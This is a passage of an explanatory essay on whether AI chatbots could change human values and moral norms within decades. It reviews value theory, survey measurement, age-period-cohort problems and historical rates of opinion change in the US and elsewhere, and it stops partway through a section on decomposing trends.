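# Can interaction with AI systems change human values and moral norms within a few decades?

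## What counts as a change in values?

People now take questions about work, family and money to AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of these questions, such as whether to move an ailing parent into a care home, have no factual answer, and the reply gives more room to some considerations than to others. Repeated over years and across whole populations, such exchanges might change what people value and what they consider right or wrong. Psychologists, sociologists, pollsters and philosophers studied such changes long before chatbots existed, but they do not all mean the same thing by "value". The claim that AI changes values can therefore mean several things, some of them trivial.

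### Values, attitudes, preferences and norms

An *attitude* is a favourable or unfavourable view of one thing, such as eating meat. A *preference* is narrower, because it ranks the options at hand, such as steak over lentils tonight. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, treats preferences as dispositions that even a small change of context can reverse. A diner who prefers steak may well pick the lentils when a vegetarian friend is at the table.

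A *value* is a general goal, such as security, equality or achievement, that a person uses to rank options across many situations. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2003) stresses that people order their values by importance. The weight a person gives one value relative to the others is its *value priority*. Eating meat can serve pleasure, tradition (the Sunday roast) and conformity (eating what the host has cooked), but it can also conflict with concern for animals and nature. Whether a person chooses to eat meat depends on how she weighs these values, and also on what she believes about farms.

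So an attitude can change while values stay the same. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) describes people in Brazil, India and the UK who associated equality with quite different things: treating all one's children alike, equal pay for women and men, an end to racism. If many people began to count animals among those whose welfare matters, views on meat could change a lot even if everyone gave welfare the same weight as before. Much of what people call moral progress or moral decline may be this kind of change, which a questionnaire about values would not detect.

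A *moral norm* is a shared rule about right conduct that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. Penalties are informal and range from gossip to ostracism. Bicchieri distinguishes social norms, which collapse without such expectations, from moral rules, which can survive without them. Someone who would refuse meat even if everyone around them ate it and saw nothing wrong with it is following a moral rule in her sense. Most rules about right conduct that a whole society shares have elements of both, and the part that depends on expectations can collapse quickly.

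### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz arranges the ten basic values in his theory around a circle. Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. The ten fall into four groups, which form two opposed pairs.

| Group | Values in it | What it favours | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation, partly hedonism | independence, novelty | Conservation |
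| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | order, self-restraint, the past | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | power, achievement, partly hedonism | one's own success and standing | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | universalism, benevolence | the welfare of others and of nature | Self-enhancement |

Schwartz (2022) also divides the circle into values that mainly regulate a person's own interests (openness and self-enhancement) and values that mainly regulate dealings with other people (conservation and self-transcendence). Researchers call the first group personal focus and the second social focus.

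Behavioural evidence supports the trade-offs that are central to the theory. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* describes a laboratory game in which students could give up a little money so that a partner gained a lot. Among students who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% did so. In every other combination the figure was between 35% and 43%, so valuing benevolence was not enough if the student also valued power. Experiments that change values directly are consistent with this. Hanel and colleagues report that raising one value also raises its neighbours and lowers its opposites.

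Schwartz built the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure these values. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as "It is important to him to be rich", and mark on a six-step scale how much each person is like them, so they never have to rate "power" by name. The original has 40 portraits, the European Social Survey uses 21, and a later version has 57 and divides the circle into 19 narrower values. Researchers then subtract each respondent's average answer from each of their answers, because a person who marks everything 5 and a person who marks everything 3 have the same priorities. The corrected scores therefore can't show someone coming to care more about every value, since a rise in one has to be offset by a fall in others.

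### Three changes that share a name

Values influence conduct only when something brings them to mind, and Schwartz cites evidence that seeing value-related words in a puzzle can be enough. A diner who has just watched a film about abattoirs might order lentils, then go back to steak a week later. Her ranking of values has not changed; the film briefly made a different part of it active. Much of the laboratory evidence on AI could reflect the same temporary effect. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) found a shift in priorities after a short chatbot conversation, but it had almost disappeared by the next task.

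Daily experience of a job can lastingly change a person's values. People whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to put more weight on self-direction and less on conformity, according to research that Schwartz cites. Repeated measurement is needed to distinguish a lasting change from a temporary fluctuation. In *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, the sociologist Stephen Vaisey (2023) uses a working rule that counts people as changed if they cross the midpoint of an agree–disagree scale and stay across, and as vacillating if they cross more than once.

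A person's values may change while the norm around them stays the same. For example, a woman gives up meat for good at forty, in a town where every wedding still has a hog roast and guests who refuse it get teased. A norm can even outlive the opinions that once supported it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed would let a flat to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would.

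The third kind is a change in what a society expects and punishes, which can also happen by itself. Suppose a university stops serving beef at official dinners. Guests learn to expect disapproval if they ask for it, so they order fish. They like beef as much as ever and rank their values as before, but the rule has changed, and their children will grow up under the new one. People can also hold convictions that the prevailing rules don't reflect. In Bicchieri's example, many people in a country privately condemn bribery, yet bribes remain common and tolerated.

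### Points, standard deviations and years

Pollsters usually report change in percentage points, and a yearly rate means little without its start and end dates. The polling firm Gallup has asked Americans each May since 2001 whether they find various kinds of conduct morally acceptable. For gay or lesbian relations, Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* gives 40% in 2001 and 71% in 2022. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* gives 62% in May 2026. Acceptance therefore rose 22 points in 25 years, or 0.9 points a year. It rose 1.5 points a year up to the 2022 peak and has fallen by more than 2 points a year since.

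Experimenters more often use the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If everyone moves up by 0.2 SD, the person in the middle now scores higher than about 58% of people did before.

Percentage points can be roughly converted to standard deviations (SD) by assuming that the approval underlying yes-or-no answers follows a bell curve of constant width. On that assumption, Gallup's 22-point change is about 0.56 SD, or 0.02 SD a year. The same shift in SD produces a smaller change in points when a view is very rare or very common. For example, 0.2 SD adds about 8 points to a view held by half the public, but only 4 to one held by a tenth. Gallup's question measures a moral attitude, so value priorities may change at a different pace. An effect measured minutes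 after a conversation cannot be converted to a yearly rate until someone measures how much of it remains months later.

### Age, period and cohort

Suppose a survey finds that people of seventy object less to eating meat than people of twenty. This could be an *age effect*, where people object less as they get older, or a *cohort effect*, where people born in the 1950s grew up with meat at every meal and will keep that outlook for life. A *period effect* changes the views of people of all ages in the same years, for example after a food scandal.

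Schwartz's data have this ambiguity. Among some 35,000 people in 20 countries, older respondents tended to put more weight on tradition (a correlation with age of 0.33) and less on stimulation (−0.37). Ageing could explain this, since novelty is more threatening to people whose strength and memory are failing. But younger Europeans also grew up richer and safer, and that could produce much the same correlations.

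Repeating a survey for decades cannot fully separate the effects of age, period (the survey year) and cohort (the birth year). As Fosse and Winship (2019) explain in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, age is always the survey year minus the birth year, so none of the three can vary while the other two stay fixed. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, gives the example of a score that rises by one point for each year of age, each calendar year and each later year of birth. A person born in 1980 and surveyed in 2020 scores 40 + 2020 + 1980 = 4,040. The score would be the same if only the calendar year mattered, at two points a year (2 × 2020 = 4,040), or if the calendar year had no effect and age and birth year counted double (80 + 3,960 = 4,040). The three versions match for every person in every year. In general, if *a*, *p* and *c* are the yearly effects of age, period and cohort,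 then *a* + *v*, *p* − *v* and *c* + *v* fit the data exactly as well for any number *v*.

Researchers can measure the sum *a* + *p*, which is how much people born in the same years change as they get older, or *within-cohort change*. They cannot tell from the data alone how much of it is due to ageing and how much to the times, even if they follow the same individuals for years. Researchers can also identify sudden jumps and bends, because the problem affects only the straight-line part of each trend. For that part, they can state an assumption, such as that ageing never lowers the score, and work out the range of answers it allows. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) does this and gives upper and lower bounds where older studies would have given a single split.

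The average view in a population can change even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Demographers call this *cohort replacement*, and how much of past change it explains is contested. If AI affects only the young, its effect on the average will grow no faster than generations turn over, but if it changes adults' views too, the average could move within a few years. Bell points out that a single development can change the average in both ways.

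### What surveys miss

In 2017 the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asked Americans about farming, and 43% of all respondents agreed with a ban on slaughterhouses (47% of those with an opinion). About 1% of Americans are vegetarian. In the same survey, 97% also agreed that eating meat is a personal choice.

Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* added a definition of a slaughterhouse and an argument on each side to the question, and support fell to 20%. Support was 8% among respondents who also had to explain their answer, though a larger survey in that format found 16%. The samples differ and the margins of error are wide (11% to 35% for the 20% figure), but the 23-point gap between the two wordings is about as large as the total change in answers to Gallup's question over 25 years. Misunderstanding may explain part of the gap,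 since in another survey 27% of those who had just backed a ban said they had not understood what they were agreeing to.

Keeping the wording constant removes much of this problem, but a change in the economy can still look like a change in values. A standard test for "materialist" values includes the goal of fighting rising prices. Schwartz notes that if this goal is replaced with creating more jobs, the test counts fewer people as materialist when inflation is high and more when unemployment is high.

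Respondents also shade their answers towards what sounds respectable. This bias cancels out of comparisons over time only if it stays constant, and it doesn't when the norm is changing. As disapproval of meat grows, more people will keep quiet about liking it, so part of the measured change in attitudes will come from people hiding their views.

People's behaviour can differ from their attitudes. In the 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere found widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States alongside tolerant behaviour. As of 2021, Hanel and colleagues knew of no study that had traced the path from values through attitudes to behaviour using what people did rather than what they reported doing.

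### What would justify a "yes"

To count, a change would have to last. A shift in which values are active during one task does not qualify, however large, and even a shift that lasts a month leaves most of the question open. The change would also have to be widespread and mostly in one direction. If AI systems nudge some users towards tradition and others away from it, many individuals may change while the society as a whole does not. A change in either value priorities or moral norms would qualify. Norms can change without any change in private priorities, so they might change first. A change of attitude on a single issue would count for much less, unless it became a rule that people expect one another to follow.

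The change would have to be traceable to AI. Establishing that requires comparing people or places that differ in their use of AI and in little else, ideally because chance determined who used it. A shift in a trend after chatbots arrived cannot establish it, because everything else that happened in those years also affects the trend.

The last consideration is the size of the change. The 22-point shift that Gallup recorded over 25 years is among the largest in its series, while the share of Americans who find extramarital affairs acceptable barely changed, from 7% in 2001 to 8% in 2025. If AI's effect reached 0.3 SD over thirty years, or about 12 points on an evenly divided question, it would be comparable to substantial recent moral shifts. An effect of only 0.03 SD would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a change in the question's wording.

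## How fast have values changed in the past?

Public opinion usually moves slowly. Since 1972 the General Social Survey (GSS) has asked representative samples of American adults many of the same questions, long enough to estimate how fast opinion ordinarily changes. In *Moving a Mountain*, Michael Rosenfeld (2017) fitted a straight line to the answers to each of the 483 attitude questions that the survey had asked at least three times over at least ten years. Counting rises and falls alike, opinion on the median question moved by 0.24 percentage points a year, and on 95% of the questions it moved by less than 0.97 points a year.

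The thirty-year columns below are his yearly rates multiplied by thirty.

| Question | Points a year | Points in 30 years | SD a year | SD in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.24 | 7 | 0.0064 | 0.19 |
| Mean | 0.34 | 10 | 0.0085 | 0.26 |
| Faster than 75% of questions | 0.50 | 15 | 0.012 | 0.36 |
| Faster than 90% | 0.79 | 24 | 0.018 | 0.54 |
| Faster than 95% | 0.97 | 29 | 0.023 | 0.69 |
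| Faster than 99% | 1.53 | 46 | 0.035 | 1.05 |
| Same-sex marriage | 1.76 | 53 | 0.037 | 1.11 |

Support for same-sex marriage rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, the largest change between first and last reading on any of the 483 questions. It changed about seven times as fast as answers to the median question.

Multiplying by thirty assumes that a trend keeps its pace. This is a modest extrapolation for the median question, because the average question had appeared in the GSS over a span of 25 years. The fastest trends soon become impossible to sustain, since approval cannot pass 100%.

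Sampling error probably inflates the median a little, because even a question on which nobody's view changed would show a small slope, and Rosenfeld's method counts that slope as change. But a straight line also misses changes that later reverse. In Rosenfeld's example, the share of Americans who named civil rights or racial problems as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% to 50% within 1963 and was back below 20% by 1965.

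He ran the same analysis on 187 questions from the American National Election Studies, which go back to 1952. The median change was 0.27 points a year, or 0.0081 SD (0.24 SD over thirty years). Part of the difference comes from less consistent question wording. In 1986, for instance, a question about "the women's liberation movement" became one about "the women's movement". Some attitudes to civil rights changed faster in the 1960s and 1970s than attitudes to same-sex marriage did later, though over fewer years and by less in total.

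These rates include every cause of change, including schooling, television, wars, recessions and the deaths of older people. If AI alone moved an attitude by 0.19 SD over thirty years, its effect would equal the total change in a typical attitude over that time. An effect of 0.3 SD would exceed the total change on more than half of the GSS questions, but not on the fastest-changing quarter. Gallup's series on the moral acceptability of gay or lesbian relations changed by 0.9 points a year, which is between the 90th and 95th percentiles.

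### Which way opinion moved

Rosenfeld measured only the speed of change. Michael Hout (2022), in *America’s Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, asked whether the changes had a common direction. He used 283 GSS variables that covered at least twenty years up to 2018, most of them attitudes and the rest behaviours or identities. He counted an answer as liberal if people who called themselves liberal were more likely to give it, and he set aside questions where this link was weak.

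Americans in the latest-born groups were more liberal than those in the earliest-born groups on 62% of the 224 opinions and attitudes, and more conservative on 5%. Among people of the same birth years, answers became more liberal over time on 51% of these questions and more conservative on 11%. The typical change was slow, but the changes added up because answers to so many questions moved in the same direction.

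Differences between generations and decades are still small compared with differences between individuals. On average, a person's birth year and the year of the interview together accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers. Two Americans interviewed on the same day in 2018 would typically disagree far more than the average American of 2018 disagreed with the average American of 1972.

The four largest changes in Hout's ranking were in behaviour: retiring, marrying, reading a newspaper and using a computer. Views about economic inequality barely changed. Answers to the GSS question about which qualities matter most in a child are closer to value priorities than an opinion on a law is. The decline in the importance of obedience ranks 122nd out of 283, and the rise in the importance of thinking for oneself ranks 181st, so on this evidence priorities have changed at a middling pace or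 slower.

Hout warns that rank does not measure importance. Party identification ranks 261st, but its slight shift towards the Republicans between 1972 and 2004 had a large political effect. Membership of voluntary associations ranks 241st, and the political scientist Robert Putnam based an influential account of American democracy on its decline.

### Fast, flat and reversing

In 1958 only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). Approval was 20% in 1968, the year after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide, and did not reach a majority until 1997 (64%). By 2021 it was 94%. The average increase was 1.4 points a year, slower than for same-sex marriage but sustained over 63 years. Support for legalising marijuana also rose quickly, from 17% in 1987 to 67% in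 2018 according to Hout, an average of 1.6 points a year. It had been falling in the decade before 1987.

American views on abortion, the usual example of stability, have changed at a typical rate. In 1975, 21% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal under any circumstances, and Gallup (2026) puts the figure at 33%. That is a rise of 0.24 points a year, the same as Rosenfeld's median. The share who call abortion morally acceptable has fluctuated more. It was 42% in 2001, 36% in 2009, 54% in 2024 and 49% in 2026. The average rise was therefore 0.3 points a year from 2001 to 2026, but 1.2 points a year from 2009 to 2024.

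GSS data fluctuate in the same way. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* finds that generations differ little, while national support for legal abortion fell in the 1980s, rose in the 1990s, fell sharply around 2000 and has gradually risen since. Support was highest in 2022, the last year in the series.

Opinion on abortion can change substantially. In Britain, acceptance of it has risen by 39 points since 1983, compared with 36 for premarital sex and 50 for homosexuality, according to British Social Attitudes survey figures in *Explaining Societal Shifts in Victim Blaming and Perpetrator Culpability for Sexual Violence*. In the United States, Hout ranks abortion 237th and gun regulation 251st, and he leaves open whether political conflict keeps opinion stable or stable opinion prolongs the conflict.

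Americans' attitudes to sex also moved in different directions. Downey estimates in *Sexual morality* that the share who call premarital sex always or almost always wrong fell from about 47% in 1972 to about 20% in 2024. Over much the same period, the share who call extramarital sex "always wrong" rose from 69% in 1976 to 84% in 2018. Downey conjectures that objections based on immediate harm to someone last longer than those based on religion or social convention. The pattern fits, but his evidence comes from only four questions, and multiple-choice answers don't reveal what people were objecting to.

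Even the fastest change in values has recently reversed direction. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, an average of 1.7 points a year, but had fallen to 65% by 2026. If it had kept rising at the earlier rate, it would have reached about 78%.

| Gallup, % of US adults | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
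|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage should be legally valid | 71 | 71 | 69 | 68 | 65 |
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 71 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 62 |

The moral measure fell mostly in a single year, whereas support for same-sex marriage has slipped gradually. Republicans account for most of both declines. The share of Republicans who favour same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while the share of Democrats stayed at 87%. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) reported a 47-point gap between the parties, the widest since Gallup first asked the question, and the gap has since grown to 50 points.

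Gallup changed its wording, asking about "homosexual behavior" until 2004 and "homosexual relations" for several years after that (Gallup 2024). But acceptance was 48% in the last year of the older term and 49% in the first year without it, so the rewording explains little of the rise. It can't explain the recent fall either. Downey also finds a small increase since 2020 in opposition to same-sex relations in the GSS.

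Americans may be becoming less accepting of a broader range of behaviours. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who find a behaviour morally acceptable fell by six to nine points for five of the 20 behaviours that Gallup tracks, including birth control, gambling and having a baby outside marriage. Acceptance of the death penalty and of medical testing on animals is also at a record low, so the change is not simply a conservative turn. Gallup puts each question to about 750 people, with a margin of error of five points either way. Some people answer several of the questions, so one unusual sample could lower several results together. The 2027 survey will give a better indication of whether acceptance is falling.

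### Beyond the United States

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed in 1971 that people who grow up in prosperity and safety care less about order and economic security, and more about self-expression and having a say. He tested this by asking people to choose among national goals. He classed those who chose keeping order and fighting rising prices as materialists, and those who chose protecting free speech and giving people more say in government as postmaterialists. Around 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one in the six West European countries he studied. *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008) reports that the two groups were about equal by 2006. Inflation affects people's answers, but a shift this large over 36 years is hard to explain by inflation alone.

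Inglehart's work grew into the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in more than 100 countries since 1981. His colleague Christian Welzel used it to track "emancipative values", such as personal autonomy and tolerance of other people's choices about sex and family. *Cultures and Persons* summarises his finding that these values rose in almost every country in his sample, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Many countries joined the survey late, so Welzel estimated some earlier scores by extending later trends backwards. These estimates can't show whether a trend began or changed direction before a country joined. *Emancipating Sexuality* reports that the rise continued in the 2011 to 2014 survey wave.

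Countries' values can move in the same direction without converging. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that values diverged across 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put answers to 40 survey questions on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the national averages were spread on each. The spread grew on 27 of the questions, including by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for euthanasia, and 42% for the importance of obedience in children.

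Most of this divergence comes from values changing in rich Western countries while changing less or not at all elsewhere. On the seven questions that diverged most, average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive, while those in Asia and Africa stayed roughly the same. Sometimes countries moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

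The set of countries changed from wave to wave, which could have produced a false trend, so Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis on 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. National values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s. The divergence is therefore real, but modest and slowing. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries have become more alike.

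Similar growth in wealth has accompanied different changes in values in different places. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On the 0-to-1 scale, the view that homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Over nearly the same years, the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong but fell from 53% to 47% in Canada. The Hong Kong increase averaged 1.6 percentage points a year, close to the pace of American change on same-sex marriage. The qualities people consider important in a child are also much closer to value priorities than their views on same-sex marriage are.

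### Abolition, before there were polls

Historians rely on laws, petitions and the founding dates of organisations to trace changes in values that came before opinion polling. British opposition to slavery is well documented in all three. In 1772 the judge Lord Mansfield ruled that a slaveholder could not forcibly take James Somerset, an enslaved man, out of England. Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783, and in 1787 a committee of twelve men, nine of them Quakers, began a national campaign in London. Five years later, Parliament received 519 petitions with some 390,000 signatures, roughly one for every 25 people in Britain.

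The law changed more slowly. The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords let the measure stall, and Parliament banned the trade only in 1807. Slavery remained legal in the colonies. Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish it in most of the empire, paid the slaveholders £20 million in compensation, and required most of the freed people to keep working for them as "apprentices" until 1838.

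The abolition campaign took five years to gather mass support, 20 to end the slave trade and 51 to end the forced labour. The relevant figure depends on whether one is interested in public protest, law or practice. None of these figures can be converted into percentage points of public opinion a year, because petitions include only people whom somebody organised to sign, and no one had asked the same population about slavery in 1760. Some who signed may have held the same values as their grandparents but begun to apply them to Africans. The case does show that a practice backed by powerful owners and accepted for centuries could become a national scandal within one adult lifetime.

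### Attitudes that last for centuries

Some differences in attitudes between places have lasted for centuries. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns where people murdered their Jewish neighbours during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350 with towns where they did not. The towns with medieval pogroms saw more violence against Jews in the 1920s, gave more votes to the Nazi Party, and sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Many of these towns had no Jewish residents for centuries in between, so the hostility can't have depended on daily contact. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

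*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) links present-day attitudes about women's work to how people's ancestors farmed. Farming with a plough takes more upper-body strength than farming with a hoe and is harder to combine with childcare, so men tended to do the fieldwork in plough societies. Descendants of those societies are more likely today to agree that men should have priority when jobs are scarce, and the women among them are less likely to have paid work. The same difference appears among children of immigrants who grew up in the same country, with the same laws and labour market, which suggests that families pass the attitude on.

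In studies of this kind, two maps can match by chance far more often than standard tests allow for, because neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly re-examined 27 such studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable with random patterns in which nearby places resembled each other, and these often predicted the modern outcome better than the real historical variable did. The plough study avoids part of this problem by comparing immigrants' children within one country, which makes it more convincing than a correlation between maps would be.

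Even where persistence is genuine, places keep their ranking relative to one another but not necessarily the same values. The World Values Survey scores countries on two scales, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that results from successive waves correlate at 0.92 and 0.95. Correlations this high mean that countries keep their relative positions, but they would be just as high if all the countries had moved a long way together.

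A region's values can change quickly even if its rank among other regions stays the same. Approval of interracial marriage in the American South rose from 33% in 1991 to 79% in 2011, but the South had the lowest approval of any US region in both years. Comparing only the regions' ranks would suggest that values had persisted, despite the 46-point rise. Claims about AI need to distinguish between these two kinds of change, since a technology could shift every country's average without changing how the countries rank.

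### Which changes get counted

Same-sex marriage comes up in almost every discussion of how quickly morals can change, and it is the most extreme of 483 cases by Rosenfeld's main measure. A forecaster who uses it as the model for the next thirty years will expect a change of 53 points, compared with 7 for one who uses the median. The fast cases show what is possible, which matters if AI turns out to be an unusual influence, but they are little help in estimating how likely such a change is on any given question.

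The 483 questions are a selective sample. Hout notes that the GSS still reflects its origins in the early 1970s, covering what was controversial then more fully than issues that emerged later. It has also dropped questions once nearly everyone agreed, including several on race that most Americans already answered liberally by 1980. The data can therefore leave out both completed moral changes and consensus that never moved. Pollsters have little reason to ask each year whether it is wrong to rob a neighbour, for example. Including such questions would probably lower the median rate of change below 0.24 points.

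Most long series also come from rich countries, whose values, according to Jackson and Medvedev, have moved furthest from the global middle. The World Values Survey covers many more places, but its data start in 1981 at the earliest, and considerably later for much of Africa and Asia. For most of the world's population, estimates of thirty-year rates of change therefore rely on short series or partly on guesswork.

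Changes in values are hardest to measure on new subjects. The GSS first asked about same-sex marriage in 1988, when the idea seemed remote, and the American National Election Studies did not ask until 2008. If the GSS had also waited until 2008, it would have no record of the first twenty years of the fastest change in its archive. Unless surveys ask early about moral questions that AI raises, such as what people owe to a chatbot or whether it is wrong to let one write a eulogy, they could also miss the first years of any change in opinion.

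## Do people change their minds, or do generations replace each other?

Long-run trends in the GSS reflect both cohort replacement and people changing their minds. A survey that draws a new sample each time cannot show whether a particular person's views changed, so sociologists study this with panels, in which the same people answer the same questions repeatedly.

### Two models of an opinion

Suppose a woman rates her agreement with a statement about working mothers at 2 out of 5 in 2006 and at 4 in 2008. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two explanations for this kind of change. Under *active updating*, something changed her mind, and any later change will start from 4. Under *settled dispositions*, she has a stable tendency, formed by early adulthood, and returns to it after temporary movement. In that case, she may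 have answered 4 because she misread the question or had a colleague's story on her mind that day.

Under active updating, each answer is the previous answer plus whatever is new (*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ). Under settled dispositions, each answer is a fixed personal baseline plus something temporary (*y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ). Telling the two models apart takes at least three interviews. The updating model predicts that she will answer 4 again in 2010. The settled model predicts about 3, because the best guess at her baseline is the average of her two earlier answers.

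Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one equation:

*y*₃ = *α* + *β*[*φ* *y*₂ + (1 − *φ*) *y*₁]

Here *φ* is the weight on the more recent answer. If everyone has a settled disposition, *φ* is 0.5, because both earlier answers are equally informative. It rises towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common. *β* measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third.

A settled disposition need not be a firm conviction. Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, examined 544 questions from ten panels and found some people who answered consistently on any given question. The broader pattern fitted people who hold conflicting considerations and report whichever is foremost in their minds when asked. Their answers should be easy to shift, but the shift should not last.

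### What three interviews reveal

Between 2006 and 2014 the GSS interviewed three groups of adults three times each, about two years apart. Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour. They found no sign of lasting change on 75 of them (about 40%), and *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6 on most of the 183.

Kiley and Vaisey's worked example is whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If all of these switches were temporary, about half of the switchers (129) would give the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. The true number is probably about 37, or 1.6% of the sample, because some of the people who changed lastingly are among the 129.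 If 37 people had really changed and half of the other 220 repeated their new answer by chance, the total would be 147.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used a stricter method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They fitted several versions of each model to all three rounds of answers instead of only predicting the third. They also analysed the three panels separately, which turned the same 183 measures into 536 sets of data (the "more than 500 questions" in their summary). The settled model fitted better in 71% of these sets and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Among measures present in all three panels, the settled model fitted better every time for 69, and the updating model did so for only three: reading a newspaper, going to a bar, and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a change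 in whether a home has a gun should tend to last.

Small rates of lasting change can add up over decades, though these results are often taken to mean that adults hardly ever change their minds. Rosenfeld's median GSS question moved by 0.24 percentage points a year, or about half a point between interviews two years apart. The entire trend could come from one adult in two hundred making a lasting change between interviews, if all those changes were in the same direction. The panels therefore show that lasting change is rare over two years, but not how much of a typical thirty-year trend it explains. The 2020 method also misses any shift that moves everyone equally, because the constant *α* absorbs it.

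### Where lasting change did appear

All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey attribute this to the issue's unusual prominence in those years, when Democratic leaders, including President Obama, endorsed same-sex marriage. Few issues can hold that much public attention at once, so on their account only a few views can change this way at a time.

On other questions, what people were judging had changed. Confidence in the executive branch had a *φ* of 0.95 in the 2008–2012 panel, during which Obama replaced George W. Bush, but 0.57 in the 2010–2014 panel, when Obama was in office throughout.

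Changes in behaviour tended to last longer than changes in opinion. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, who help keep the habit going. Switching parties often involves a new registration, while a person can stop thinking of herself as a liberal without anyone noticing. In the 2021 analysis, the updating model fit better in 50% of the data sets on religious behaviour and 41% of those on social behaviour, compared with 16% overall.

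A few exceptions have no obvious explanation, such as views on whether children should learn to obey or to think for themselves. Kiley suggests that having children may change people's views on such matters, though only a small share of adults changed even these views.

### What longer panels add

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) covers 428 measures of attitudes and values from six long-running panels in five countries. People changed in lasting ways over their lives, and the change depended partly on their earlier experiences. But these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people.

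*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* appears to conflict with Kiley and Vaisey largely because it asks a different question. It argues that earlier work tested whether people change but should have measured how much they change. Across 609 measures from seven surveys, change within individuals was common but generally small. In the United States, it was less common among college graduates than among people without a degree.

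*Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) found that major life events usually had little effect on adults' political views. It examined six events: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. It used four panels in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which followed people for between 11 and 36 years. For each event, it compared the change in people who went through it with the change over the same years in similar people who had not. On 40 measures of political views, each scaled from 0 to 1, the median effect was 0.01, and only seven of the 240 estimates exceeded 0.05.

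The main exception was starting work, which shifted two measures of attitudes to immigrants by 0.08 to 0.10 and reduced trust in other people. After starting work, people with low or moderate interest in politics shifted by 0.13 to 0.16 on whether foreigners should have equal chances, while those with high interest did not shift measurably.

Individual answers moved far more than this over the years of the study. The median person's answer shifted by 0.14 in either direction, and a third of the shifts exceeded 0.25. Some of that is measurement error, and life events explain little of the rest. Keskintürk's design can't show whether something else explains it, because it subtracts any change shared by people with and without the event. A technology that almost everyone takes up in the same years could change views substantially without affecting his estimates.

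Even a good panel leaves some ambiguity about who changed. *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2026) uses simulations to show that the same survey answers can come from many people shifting slightly or from a few switching sides completely. The difference matters for forecasting because, if only a few switched, they may be the only people open to changing.

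### Splitting a trend into two parts

Repeated surveys of new samples cover much longer periods than panels do. In 1989 the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published a simple way to divide the trend in such surveys between changed minds and replacement. The analyst regresses people's answers on the survey year and the birth year:

answer = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × survey year + *b*₂ × birth year

The slope *b*₁ is the yearly change among people born in the same year, and *b*₂ is the difference between people born one year apart. Multiplying each slope by the change in the average of its variable gives the two parts:

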